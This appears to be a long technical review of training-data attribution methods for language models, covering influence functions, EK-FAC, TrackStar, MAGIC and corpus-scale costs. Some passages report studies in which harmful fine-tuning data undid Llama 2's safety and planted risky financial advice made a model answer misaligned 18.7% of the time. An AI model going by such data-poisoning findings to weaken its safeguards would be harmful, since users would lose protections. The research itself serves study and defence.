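The class-matching task favours representation similarity because Li and colleagues assumed that the most influential examples belong to the same class as the test example, though an example from another class could have more influence. To check, they retrained the models on the examples that each method had selected. For emotions and sentence transformations, the examples selected by similarity produced better models than those selected by influence. For arithmetic, every method's selection worked about as well as the full dataset. The labels probably don't explain the failure on harmful data either, since Li and colleagues had shown that those examples caused the behaviour.

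Li and colleagues attribute the failures partly to damping. A model with many parameters and few training examples has a loss that is flat in most directions, and in a flat direction the damped inverse Hessian is 1/λ, where λ is the damping constant. They argue that this makes the whole matrix close to a multiple of the identity, which turns the influence function into gradient similarity. In their tests, one of the two methods that use the Hessian gave almost the same results as the method that leaves it out. Their argument has a gap, though, because the gradients of the training examples lie mainly along the directions that are not flat. With λ = 0.1, the damped inverse is 10 in a flat direction but about 0.1 in a direction with a curvature of 10.

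Li and colleagues also point to uncertain convergence, since the accuracy of the influence estimates fluctuated during fine-tuning while representation similarity stayed accurate. But they consider the most fundamental cause to be that a change in parameters need not change behaviour. Harmful and harmless data moved Llama 2's parameters the same distance, about 0.13, yet only the harmful data affected its safety. This is weak evidence against influence functions, because the formula multiplies the movement by the query's gradient and so accounts for its direction as well as its length.

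### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

Luo and colleagues asked whether influence functions identify the wrong examples or whether deleting and upweighting are poor ways to use the right ones. They studied abstention, meaning declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to score the 64,000 training examples by their estimated effect on 300 abstaining answers, and selected the 1,600 examples at each end of the ranking. They then retrained each model from its base after deleting one of these groups, doubling its weight or rewriting its responses. The rewritten responses either declined to answer or agreed to comply, with the instructions unchanged.

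Deleting or upweighting the chosen examples didn't reliably work better than doing the same to random examples, and sometimes moved abstention in the opposite direction to the prediction. Larger weights and larger groups did not produce a clearer pattern. Rewriting the examples moved abstention in the intended direction in all four models.

After ordinary fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2, abstained on 46.9% of unanswerable questions. Rewriting 1,600 random responses as abstentions raised this to 50.2%. Rewriting the examples with the highest influence scores raised it to 59.7%, and rewriting those with the lowest scores raised it to 63.3%. The model also became somewhat too cautious, as the share of its abstentions that were justified fell from 77% to 71% with the highest-scoring examples and to 68% with the lowest-scoring ones.

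The choice of examples clearly mattered, because the same rewriting had less effect on random ones. Rankings from a 1-billion-parameter model also worked for the three other models, where rewriting the selected examples generally had much larger effects than rewriting random ones. Reusing rankings in this way could reduce the compute needed for scoring. But rewriting adds new material to the data, so its effect does not show where the original behaviour came from. Tracing that origin requires predicting the effect of deleting examples, which the scores did poorly.

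Luo and colleagues found the same contrast when they tested whether the model refused harmful requests. On one benchmark, it refused 84.1% of requests after ordinary fine-tuning, 82.5% after they deleted the supposedly most helpful examples and 80.6% after they deleted random ones. When they instead rewrote the responses in those supposedly helpful examples to comply, refusals fell to 41.6%, compared with 63.1% when they rewrote random ones.

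### What the base model already contains

Deletion may have so little effect because the behaviour was largely in place before fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, came to favour this explanation after they tried to remove seven behaviours from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The behaviours included bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They fine-tuned the midtrained model with LoRA on about 25,000 examples. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples using EK-FAC, activations or another language model's judgement, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained.

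Refusal was the only behaviour that targeted removal reduced much more than random removal did. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained both "valid" and a word such as "feelings", yet removing 10% of the data did not reduce how often the model told users their feelings were valid. Stripping the bold markers from every training example did not change how often the model used bold text. Every behaviour except refusal also appeared to some degree after training on coding problems alone.

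To check that their methods could work at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. A model trained on the mix gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that a language-model judge rated most suspect reduced this to zero. Removing 6,000 chosen using EK-FAC reduced it only to 12.2%, not much better than the 13.9% after random removal. The judge found the planted data almost perfectly but still failed on most of the seven broad behaviours, so the poor results for those behaviours can't be due only to EK-FAC.

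Rosser and Lee suggest that midtraining had already given the model an assistant-like character that included many of these behaviours, and that almost any fine-tuning on conversations would bring it out. In support of this, starting the midtrained model's answer with "Okay," closed part of the gap between it and the fine-tuned model for most of the behaviours. They acknowledge that every training example might instead teach a little of each behaviour. Their scaled-down fine-tuning is also a limitation. It used 1% of the full dataset, and the resulting model gave a usable assistant answer only about half the time, compared with 98% for the published model.

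Other results fit the view that fine-tuning often brings out abilities the base model already has. Llama 2 could hardly have learned everything it needed to answer hundreds of other harmful requests from a handful of harmful examples. The 5% of conversations that Kowal and colleagues kept improved instruction-following as much as the full dataset did, which would be surprising if fine-tuning had to teach the underlying skills.

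However, what the base model already has may not have come from ordinary web text, since Olmo 3's midtraining mix included instructions. Rosser and Lee also tested the model before midtraining, and it gave usable assistant answers only 0.6% of the time. After four times as much fine-tuning, it showed mostly the same behaviours, and removing selected examples worked somewhat better.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

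Training for mathematical reasoning now usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and software rewards those with the correct final answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions trained this way on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds.

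An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 5%, and reinforcement learning changes these rates to 90% and zero. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 17.5% to 45%. With 100 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only the first. On this reading, the training helps the model more reliably produce solutions it could already find, but makes it lose some of the rarer ones.

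Pass@k counts any correct answer, even though a model that makes hundreds of attempts may reach one through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the written reasoning to be correct, and argues that reinforcement learning does encourage correct reasoning.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can add abilities. It proposes that a model can learn skills from smaller problems that it sometimes solves, then combine them in longer solutions. The paper thus responds to critics who point out that a model gets no reward to learn from if it never produces a correct solution. Some experiments on synthetic tasks, such as reaching a target number by arithmetic, have found large gains in pass@k, which would be unlikely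 if training only made existing solutions more frequent.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It would solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but nobody would have found the complete solution by sampling from it.

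*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still describes the question as open. It cites evidence that base models already backtrack and check their work, and that reasoning models mainly learn when to do so. It also cites a result that a short opening cue, such as "Alright" for one model, recovers much of the gain from reinforcement learning.

Even if reinforcement learning adds abilities, pre-training still plays a large part, because the model has to write the solutions that earn rewards, and what it can write depends on its earlier training. But if reinforcement learning combines skills into new ones, a ranking of pre-training documents would help explain the original skills but not how the model learned to combine them.

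### Tracing a fine-tuned model back to pre-training

A multi-stage influence function is meant to trace the effect of a pre-training document through fine-tuning. An early version applied only to models with a simple classifier added to a frozen pre-trained part. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended it to fine-tuning that changes all the parameters.

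Their derivation treats the fine-tuned parameters, θ_ft, as the minimum of the fine-tuning loss plus a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained parameters, θ_pt:

L_ft(θ) + (α/2) × ‖θ − θ_pt‖²

Reweighting a pre-training document z moves θ_pt, as in an ordinary influence function. That changes the point towards which the penalty pulls, so θ_ft moves too. For a query measure m, the resulting score is, up to its sign and a constant factor,

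∇m(θ_ft)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_pt)

H_pt and H_ft are the Hessians of the pre-training and fine-tuning losses.

For a single parameter, changing θ_pt by 1 changes θ_ft by α/(h + α), where h is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. If the fine-tuning data don't constrain the parameter, h is zero and the whole change carries over. With α = 0.0001 and h = 0.01, only about 1% does. The formula therefore assumes that fine-tuning overwrites pre-training wherever the fine-tuning data strongly constrain the parameters.

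Actual fine-tuning usually has no such penalty, and the parameters stay near their starting values because training is short. Bao and colleagues tested the assumption on two pairs of base and fine-tuned models with 560 million and about 3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning moved the parameters by at most 8% of their original size, and the penalty would have added only 0.0184 and 0.0047 to final losses of 1.61 and 0.82. The models therefore stayed close to their starting points, but they may not have reached the minimum that the formula describes. The penalty is also small partly because α is small, and a small α weakens the assumed link between the two sets of parameters.

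Bao and colleagues tested the method by asking the smaller fine-tuned model factual questions, such as where a person was born, and ranking sentences from a separate collection, some of which stated the answer. With little damping, the multi-stage function ranked the correct sentences higher than a single-stage influence function, gradient similarity or word matching did. With more damping, both influence functions gave much the same results as gradient similarity, as Li and colleagues' argument would predict. Even the best results were far from perfect. The test also counts a sentence as correct if it states the fact, so it measures corroboration.

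For a real pre-training corpus, Bao and colleagues first narrow the search to documents similar in meaning to the query, because computing a gradient for every document would take about as much computation as another pass of training. This shortcut suits facts better than general abilities, because a document that helped a model learn to reason may have nothing in common with the problem the model later solves.

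When asked where fortune cookies come from, the larger fine-tuned model answered China. According to the Wikipedia article with the highest score, fortune cookies are not a Chinese tradition, and bakers in Kyoto made a very similar cookie in the 19th century. The article was clearly relevant to the question but contradicted the answer it was supposed to have influenced.

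## The cost of scoring a pre-training corpus, and who has the corpus

Scoring a document requires that document's own gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. Training makes the same two passes over every document, so ranking a whole corpus for a single query takes about as much compute as pre-training (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*). The gradients from the original training run can't be reused, because the software adds up the gradients of all the documents in a batch and discards the sum after each step.

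A common rule of thumb is that the forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token and the backward pass about four. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and its 5.93 trillion training tokens, the total is about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. Grosse and colleagues estimated that running both passes over a pre-training corpus would cost millions of dollars for the models of 2023. Without some way to reduce the computation, every new query would require running them again.

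Storing the gradients would avoid the repetition, but each gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) used an 8-billion-parameter model and a corpus of 365 million passages. The arithmetic below assumes 2 bytes per number.

| | Full gradient | Projection to 65,536 numbers |
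|---|---|---|
| One passage | 16 gigabytes | 131 kilobytes |
| 365 million passages | 5.8 exabytes | 48 terabytes |
| Number of 20-terabyte disks | About 292,000 | 3 |

Chang and colleagues stored projections of this size, about 122,000 times smaller than the full gradients. Most of the other shortcuts also replace something exact with a smaller substitute, and each loses different information.

The simplest way to reduce the work is to score repeated documents only once. Olmo 3's developers repeated text they judged to be high quality, and *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's 3.87 billion training documents include only 1.26 billion different ones. Copies of a document have the same gradient in the finished model, so removing them cuts the work by about two thirds. A researcher still has to count the copies to estimate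 a document's total contribution.

### Splitting the curvature into factors

EK-FAC makes it computationally feasible to approximate the inverse Hessian. It treats each layer separately, so it ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, it relies on the gradient for one token being the product of two much shorter vectors. If the layer multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W, and s is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, then the gradient for W is saᵀ.

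The layer's curvature depends on the average of every product of two entries in that gradient. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full curvature matrix would have about 281 trillion entries. An older method, K-FAC, replaces it with two matrices, the average of aaᵀ and the average of ssᵀ, which have 16.8 million entries each. Calling these A and S, the inverse can be applied to a gradient matrix V with two ordinary multiplications:

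S⁻¹ V A⁻¹

This shortcut assumes that the size of the input is unrelated to the size of the output gradient. Suppose a layer has one input and one output, and a² and s² are both 1 for half of the tokens and both 9 for the other half. The true average of a²s² is 41, but multiplying the two averages gives 25. EK-FAC keeps the main directions of A and S but corrects this error by measuring the curvature along each combined direction from actual gradients, which gives 41 in this example. Damping then only requires adding λ to each measured value.

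The corrected version stores the directions and the measured values. For a square layer, these take three times as much memory as the weights. For a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs, they take 5.25 times as much. Ruis and colleagues had to estimate more than 300 billion numbers this way for their two models, which have 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used 100,000 documents and had to do this only once per model.

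Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC on small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC matched the proximal Bregman response about as well as a standard iterative method, and was orders of magnitude faster when they had several queries. They applied it only to the MLP layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a model's parameters. They left out the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and acknowledged that this probably misses some influence.

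EK-FAC doesn't reduce the number of document gradients, and Ruis and colleagues found that these remained the bottleneck.

### Compressing the queries

Grosse and colleagues first tried to reduce the number of documents for which they had to compute gradients. They used TF-IDF, a standard search technique that favours documents sharing rare words with the query, to select 10,000 candidate sequences. This takes little compute, but like the similarity search that Bao and colleagues used, it can miss influential documents that have little in common with the query. It also makes queries hard to compare. If two queries have different influential documents, that may be because the search selected different candidates.

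As an alternative, Grosse and colleagues went through unfiltered text once and scored each document for many queries at the same time. The software computes a document's gradient, takes its dot product with every query's gradient and then discards it. All the query gradients have to stay in memory, and each is as large as the model. They therefore applied the inverse Hessian to each query gradient and approximated the result for each layer with a product of two thin matrices, as in LoRA. With a rank of 32, this takes 64 times less memory for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. The error in the final scores was negligible, and hundreds of queries fitted in memory.

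The drawback is that researchers have to choose all their queries in advance. To try a differently worded query after seeing the results, they have to go through the text again. Ruis and colleagues, who used a faster version of this compression, could fit about 80 queries in memory and had the resources to go through their sample only once.

### Compressing the documents

Researchers can instead project the document gradients, store them, and use them to answer new questions later. A random projection replaces a long vector with a much shorter one. Each entry of the short vector is a sum of the original entries, multiplied by random weights. Dot products between the short vectors are close to those between the long ones, because the random errors mostly cancel.

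Projecting the gradient directly would be impractical, because a random matrix that reduces 8 billion numbers to 65,536 has about 5 × 10¹⁴ entries. The two-sided projection avoids this by multiplying each layer's gradient matrix by a small random matrix on each side. Pruthi and colleagues described it in their work on TracIn, and Chang and colleagues note that it is equivalent to LoGra, which Choe and colleagues proposed in 2024.

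Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs and outputs, and we want to reduce its gradient to a 16 × 16 matrix. Since the gradient for each token is saᵀ, the software can use two random matrices to reduce s and a to 16 numbers each before multiplying them. This gives the same result as projecting the full gradient, without having to compute it. The two random matrices have about 131,000 entries in total, whereas projecting the full gradient directly to 256 numbers would need a matrix with 4.3 billion.

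An ordinary random projection adds noise. When it reduces two unrelated gradients to 65,536 numbers, the typical error in their cosine similarity is about 1/√65,536, or 0.004. Among 365 million passages, the largest chance errors would be about six times that, or 0.023, so a passage with a true similarity of 0.01 would be hard to pick out. This could matter for a general capability if thousands of documents each contribute a little, although averaging the scores of many documents would cancel much of the noise.

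### TrackStar

Chang and colleagues combined projection with several corrections in a method they call TrackStar. It calculates a score in five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for all the model's parameters except the token embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token at the input. For a query, count only the loss on the completion.
2. Divide each entry by the typical size of the gradient for that parameter. The optimizer, the part of the training software that decides how far to move each parameter, already keeps an estimate of this.
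3. Project the result to 65,536 numbers.
4. Correct for curvature, using a matrix estimated from the projected gradients.
5. Scale the vector to length one.

The score is the dot product of the document's vector and the query's vector, which is their cosine similarity.

Step 2 prevents a few parameters with unusually large gradients from dominating the score and brings the calculation closer to what the optimizer did in training. It must come before the projection because each projected number mixes many parameters.

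The curvature matrix in step 4 combines one estimated from the training passages with one estimated from the queries:

R = λR_query + (1 − λ)R_train

Chang and colleagues set λ to 0.99 when scoring passages from the pre-training corpus. Without the query part, the highest-ranked passages often just resembled the wording of the question template. The query part reduces the weight of about 1,000 of the 65,536 components, which are the ones that are large across the whole set of queries.

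This correction makes sense for facts, where the template is a distraction, but it is riskier for general capabilities. Algebra questions share a format, but they also all require the skill of solving equations. If that skill produces large gradient components in every query, the correction may suppress the skill the researcher wants to trace.

Step 5 is the usual remedy for documents with very large gradients, but it also discards information. A document that the model already predicts almost perfectly can score as high as one that would change the model a lot. A TrackStar score therefore ranks documents without estimating how much the loss would change if one were removed, and adding up a group's scores doesn't give the effect of removing the group.

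The corrections made a large difference when Chang and colleagues searched a realistic number of candidates. They tested TRAK, an earlier projection method, on finding sentences that state a given fact. They scored it by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct sentence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. TRAK scored 0.401 when each query had 300 wrong candidates but 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences, so a method that works on a few hundred candidates may be useless on a corpus. Chang and colleagues attribute the failure largely to TRAK's output function and its lack of length scaling.

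TrackStar was hard for outsiders to use until recently. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first open-source version, along with two methods that model the course of training. The library, also called Bergson, can store gradients on disk and spread the work over many machines.

### What the largest studies covered

The table compares four of the largest studies. The last column gives an estimate of the minimum work, calculated with the rule of six operations per parameter per token rather than taken from the studies.

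| Study | Largest model | Text scored | Share of the corpus | Queries | Operations for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion parameters | At least 5.1 billion tokens | A fraction | Dozens | At least 1.6 × 10²¹ |
| Ruis and colleagues | 35 billion | 2.5 billion tokens | A sample | 80 per model | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Chang and colleagues | 8 billion | 160 billion tokens | All | 5,415 | 8 × 10²¹ |
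| Matlin and colleagues | 7 billion | 10.5 billion tokens | 0.45% of unique documents | 17,267, averaged into 4 | 4 × 10²⁰ |

Only Chang and colleagues scored an entire corpus. They could because they had trained the model themselves on a fairly small corpus, English C4, a public collection of web text less than 3% of the size of Olmo 3's corpus. Training made two passes over C4, so scoring it once took about half as many operations as training.

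The other teams scored samples, and how much this matters depends on what they were looking for. A random sample of one document in 200 has a 61% chance of containing none of the 100 most influential documents for a query. But the same sample may be enough to estimate the average influence of a large category, such as news articles.

Grosse and colleagues estimated how large a sample they needed by fitting a curve to the highest scores. They concluded that, for most queries, about 5 million random sequences would contain at least ten as influential as the top ten found with TF-IDF. They searched at least 10 million to be safe, but still expected to have missed some sequences with higher scores. Ruis and colleagues sampled 5 million documents from across all of pre-training, in roughly the same proportions as the training data.

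Matlin and colleagues sampled differently because they wanted to compare categories. They sorted Olmo 3's web pages and PDF documents by 24 topics and 24 formats, which gives 576 categories, and took 10,000 documents from each category that had enough. The largest category has more than 100,000 times as many documents as the smallest, so a proportional sample of the same size would have left 426 categories with fewer than 10,000. Equal samples let them measure rare kinds of text, but the resulting averages don't account for how much of each kind the corpus contains. The category with the highest average score on one benchmark has only about 34,000 documents in the corpus, and weighting the categories by size changed which ones contributed most in total.

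The sample also leaves out Wikipedia and the corpus's dedicated collections of code, mathematics and scientific papers, because the classification was designed for web pages. These collections make up about 13% of the unique documents. They are among the most plausible sources of useful training text for the study's two science benchmarks.

Matlin and colleagues saved more work by averaging the query gradients for each benchmark, which reduces 17,267 questions to four vectors. Averaging keeps what the questions have in common but hides their differences. Matlin and colleagues also used TrackStar's curvature correction, which suppresses some of what the questions have in common. It is hard to tell how much of a shared skill survives both steps.

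Ruis et al. and Matlin et al. both computed the document gradients with the base model and the query gradients with a fine-tuned version, because the fine-tuned model followed instructions more reliably. Using two models requires the further assumption that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can be replaced with the identity matrix.

The work on Olmo 3 took about 40,000 GPU-hours. Computing the document gradients took half of that, sorting 1.26 billion documents into categories took another 10,000 hours, and unlearning experiments to check the results took 6,000. Computing the query gradients took only 20. The stored index of document gradients occupies about 44 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop, and scoring it against a new benchmark doesn't require GPUs.

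### Who has the corpus

Compression methods don't help a researcher who can't read the training data. Developers of the leading commercial models keep their corpora private, and many who publish a model's parameters don't publish its training text. Anyone with the parameters can compute the gradient for any document, but they can't know whether that document was in the corpus.

Three of the four studies in the table came mainly from companies (Anthropic, Cohere and Google DeepMind). The Anthropic and Cohere studies used models trained on private data, so outsiders can't repeat their searches. The fourth study came mainly from Georgia Tech. *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes it as an example of work that had mostly been confined to large laboratories. Ai2 has an interest in saying so because it makes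 Olmo 3, but the team did rely on Ai2's published corpus, checkpoints and evaluation tools.

Matlin and colleagues list three families of models that are open enough for this work:

- Olmo, whose latest training corpus is Dolma 3
- Pythia, a set of models of different sizes trained on a corpus called the Pile
- models trained on the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text.

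Open corpora let researchers confirm that a document was in the training data, count its copies, and draw a sample suited to their question. They also let others repeat the work on a different model. The project page for *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) lists repeats on two other open models, Comma 7B and DCLM 7B, as in progress. Saved checkpoints also let researchers compute gradients at earlier points in training. But the largest and most capable models do not have open corpora, and Grosse and colleagues found that influential documents can differ greatly with model size.

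Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, studied what an outsider can do without the model's parameters. They mainly trained a proxy model on the same data and used it to compute the scores. These scores were a good approximation when the proxy belonged to the same architecture family as the original, even if the two differed in size. Proxies from a different family failed, even after they were trained to imitate the original model's outputs.

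They also found that scores from a completely untrained network carry some useful information. Using these scores could save a great deal of computation in data selection. But they are a reason for caution in attribution, because an untrained network has learned nothing from any document. A useful ranking must therefore partly reflect similarity between texts as the architecture processes them.

All these experiments assume full access to the training data. Zhang and colleagues consider missing data a more severe problem than a missing model, because it leaves no documents to score. They point out that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish detailed summaries of their training data. A summary may show that a corpus contains textbooks or computer code, but nobody can compute a gradient from it. An outsider could score a public corpus as a stand-in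 for the private one and learn which kinds of text would affect a model, but could only guess whether such text gave the model its abilities.

### Is cost still the main obstacle?

There is a good case that a developer with its own corpus could now score all of it, given the budget. The work grows in proportion to the size of the model and the corpus, and stored projections can be reused for any number of later queries. At the speed of the Olmo 3 study, computing gradients for all 1.26 billion unique documents would take about 4.5 million GPU-hours, or $9 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Matlin and colleagues call a sample approaching the whole corpus infeasible for their method, which is true for a university team.

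That figure could probably be much lower. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took at most 1.2 million GPU-hours to train on nearly 6 trillion tokens. At the same efficiency, a forward and backward pass over 10.5 billion tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model would take less than 500 GPU-hours, while the study needed 20,000. Matlin and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic and processed 1,024 tokens at a time, which may explain much of the difference. Computing separate gradients for each document will always be slower than computing one sum for a large batch, but better engineering could still greatly reduce a gap of at least 40 times.

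The opposing argument is that more computation would produce more scores without making them more accurate. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that follow an example's effect through the later training steps. These methods usually assume a simple optimizer, although most language models are trained with a more complicated one, AdamW. The paper compares the methods' estimates with the actual effect of leaving an example out of one training step. Modelling AdamW correctly raised the rank correlation between the two from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2 in one setting. For a Llama model of about 1 billion parameters, trained at the highest of three learning rates, it rose only from 0.16 to 0.28. The remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps still to come, and pre-training has many steps. TrackStar's use of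 the optimizer's estimates corrects only part of the mismatch.

Matlin and colleagues say access to open data is the binding constraint on extending their work to other models, and for anyone outside the leading companies that is hard to dispute. Even with an open corpus, cost limits how much a university team can score. A large developer has neither problem and could score everything it trained on, perhaps for less than the price of a training run. It would then have a complete ranking of its documents, but it would not know how well that ranking predicts how the model would differ if some documents had been missing.

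## When an example was seen during training

A ranking of a whole corpus would still be computed from the finished model, which does not record the order in which it learned things. Even a model with one parameter and two training steps can show why the order matters.

Suppose the parameter starts at 0 and each step moves it halfway towards a training value. The data are 2 and 4. If the 2 comes first, the parameter moves to 1 and then to 2.5. Without the 2 it would end at 2, so removing the 2 changes the result by 0.5. If the 4 comes first, the parameter moves to 2 and the second step leaves it there, so removing the 2 changes nothing.

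An influence function applied to the final parameter gets the first case wrong. The final parameter is 2.5, so another training step on the 2 would lower it, and the formula estimates that removing the 2 would raise the parameter to 2.75. Removing the 2 would actually lower the parameter to 2, because training used the 2 when the parameter was at 0, and that step raised it.

A better formula for the finished model wouldn't help. Another run could start at −2 and train on the 2 before the 4. It would move to 0 and then to 2, where the run from 0 also ended after training on the 4 first. The two runs have the same data and the same final parameter, so a method that uses only these must give the same answer for both. But removing the 2 would change the final parameter by 1 in the run from −2 and leave it unchanged in the run from 0. To distinguish the two runs, a method needs the path each one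 took, which only a record of the run can supply.

### Following an example through the later steps

TracIn uses parameters saved during training, but it credits an example only with the effect of the step that used it. In the run that took the 2 first, that step moved the parameter by 1. The next step moved the parameter halfway towards the 4, which cut the 2's contribution to 0.5. "Unrolling" methods also track how later steps alter the effect of earlier ones.

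With plain gradient descent, a small shift in the parameters before a step is multiplied by (I − ηH) during the step, where η is the step size and H is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. The estimated change in the loss on a query q from leaving example z out of step s is therefore

η_s × ∇L(q, θ_T)ᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) ∇L(z, θ_s)

θ_s is the parameters just before step s, and θ_T is the parameters at the end. In the example, the step size is 0.5, the curvature is 1 and the gradient for the 2 at the start is −2. Leaving out the 2 changes the final parameter by 0.5 × 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, which is correct. Unlike the classical formula, this one doesn't assume that training converged.

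The product also shows which early documents have a lasting effect. If η times the curvature is 0.01 in some direction, a thousand later steps reduce a shift in that direction to about 0.004% of its size. At 0.00001, 99% of the shift remains. Later training therefore erases the direct effect of early documents in the parameter directions that the later data constrain strongly. Where the curvature is negative, the shift grows.

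Computing a Hessian for every step of a long training run is impractical. SOURCE, which Bae, Lin and colleagues introduced in a 2024 paper on approximate unrolling, divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each one. This lets it approximate thousands of steps using a handful of checkpoints. Its tests included fine-tuning BERT and GPT-2, both small by current standards. Because of the approximation, SOURCE can't distinguish documents by their place within a segment, and it averages out any sudden change within one.

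### Differentiating through the whole run

The alternative is to avoid the approximation. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, treat training as one long calculation whose inputs are the weights of the training examples. They differentiate the query's loss with respect to those weights, using an algorithm called REPLAY that works backwards through the run:

1. Compute how the query's loss depends on the final state, which includes the parameters and the optimizer's running averages.
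2. Reload the state and the batch from the last step, and compute how the weight of each example in the batch affected the loss through that step.
3. Work out how the loss depends on the state before that step.
4. Repeat until the start of the run, then add up the contributions of each example.

The result is the exact slope for that run. The only remaining approximation is extrapolating linearly from the slope to estimate the effect of removal.

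REPLAY needs every intermediate state, but saving them all would take too much space, so it keeps about log T states for a run of T steps and recomputes the others as needed. This takes T + T log T training steps in total. With base-2 logarithms, a 1,024-step run would need 10 saved states and 11,264 steps. Saving more states reduces the recomputation, and Ilyas and Engstrom report that each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which took about 47 days to train, one query would take between 141 and 235 days on the same hardware.

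The method also requires training to be smooth: a small change in the weights of the examples must change the slope only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. AdamW, for instance, divides by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, and the derivative of that square root grows without limit as the average approaches zero. Adding a small constant under the root fixes this. Ilyas and Engstrom also found that starting with a few hundred ordinary training steps is enough to make the rest of the run smooth, but the method then cannot attribute anything to the data in those first steps.

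Ilyas and Engstrom tested their attribution scores with the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses of models retrained without many different random subsets of the training data. They fixed the starting parameters and the order of the data so that only the removals changed the result. When they removed 1% of the data, the score was 0.96 for a small image network trained on CIFAR-10, where the best earlier method reached 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters fine-tuned with LoRA, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%, because the linear approximation holds only near the original dataset.

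These are by far the best scores for any method in deep learning. But both language models in the tests, Gemma-2B and a 125-million-parameter GPT-2, were already pre-trained, and Ilyas and Engstrom tracked only their fine-tuning.

### Spreading the cost over many queries

MAGIC needs a separate pass for each query, so studying hundreds of queries takes a lot of compute. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes. Because differentiation is linear, a pass that starts from a weighted sum of several queries' gradients returns the same weighted sum of their scores. The method computes a limited number of these sums and estimates each query's scores from them.

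Suppose two training examples have scores of 3 and 1 for query A, and 1 and 3 for query B. A single pass for A + B returns 4 and 4. The best estimate of A's scores from scaling this result is 2 and 2, which has the right total but no longer shows which example mattered more for A.

Which sums to use depends on the goal. In both of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the size of the scores varied between queries by more than seven orders of magnitude. Their first algorithm, MAGE, is designed to reproduce the whole table of scores, so it concentrates on the queries with large scores. Their second, SPELL, gives every query equal weight and predicts the results of retraining better on average.

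Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 92-million-parameter language model for 256 steps on 2,048 passages of simple stories. Computing exact scores took one pass for each of 500 queries and gave a linear datamodeling score of 0.995. With 50 passes, a tenth as many, SPELL scored 0.39, about three fifths lower, while computing exact scores for only 50 of the queries gave an average of 0.27. With 100 passes, SPELL reached 0.55. The results were similar for an image network trained for 2,000 steps, although even the exact scores reached only 0.91 there.

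For a general capability, the linearity may be more useful than the algorithms built on it. If the target is the average loss on a set of test questions, that average is a weighted sum, and one pass gives its exact slope however many questions there are. The compute needed for that pass still grows with the length of the training run.

### How errors accumulate

Deng and colleagues, whose correction for AdamW improved the estimates for GPT-2 and Llama, also examined the sources of the remaining error. In a small image network, nearly all of it came from the straight-line approximation rather than from other sources such as hardware rounding.

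The corrected estimates were much more accurate at lower learning rates. For Llama, their correlation with the actual effects rose from 0.28 at the highest learning rate to 0.67 at one twelfth of that rate. For a small image network, it rose from 0.09 to 0.79 when the learning rate was a hundred times lower. Each step adds an error that grows with the size of the step, and later steps carry it forward. Near the end of a run, when few steps remained, the corrected method ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate Deng and colleagues tried on their image networks.

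To choose data during training, they score each candidate by its estimated effect K steps ahead. A larger K captures more of the candidate's effect but also adds more error, and the best K rose from 5 to 25 as they cut the learning rate by a factor of 100. Looking a few steps ahead generally worked as well as, or better than, scoring the candidates over a complete earlier run.

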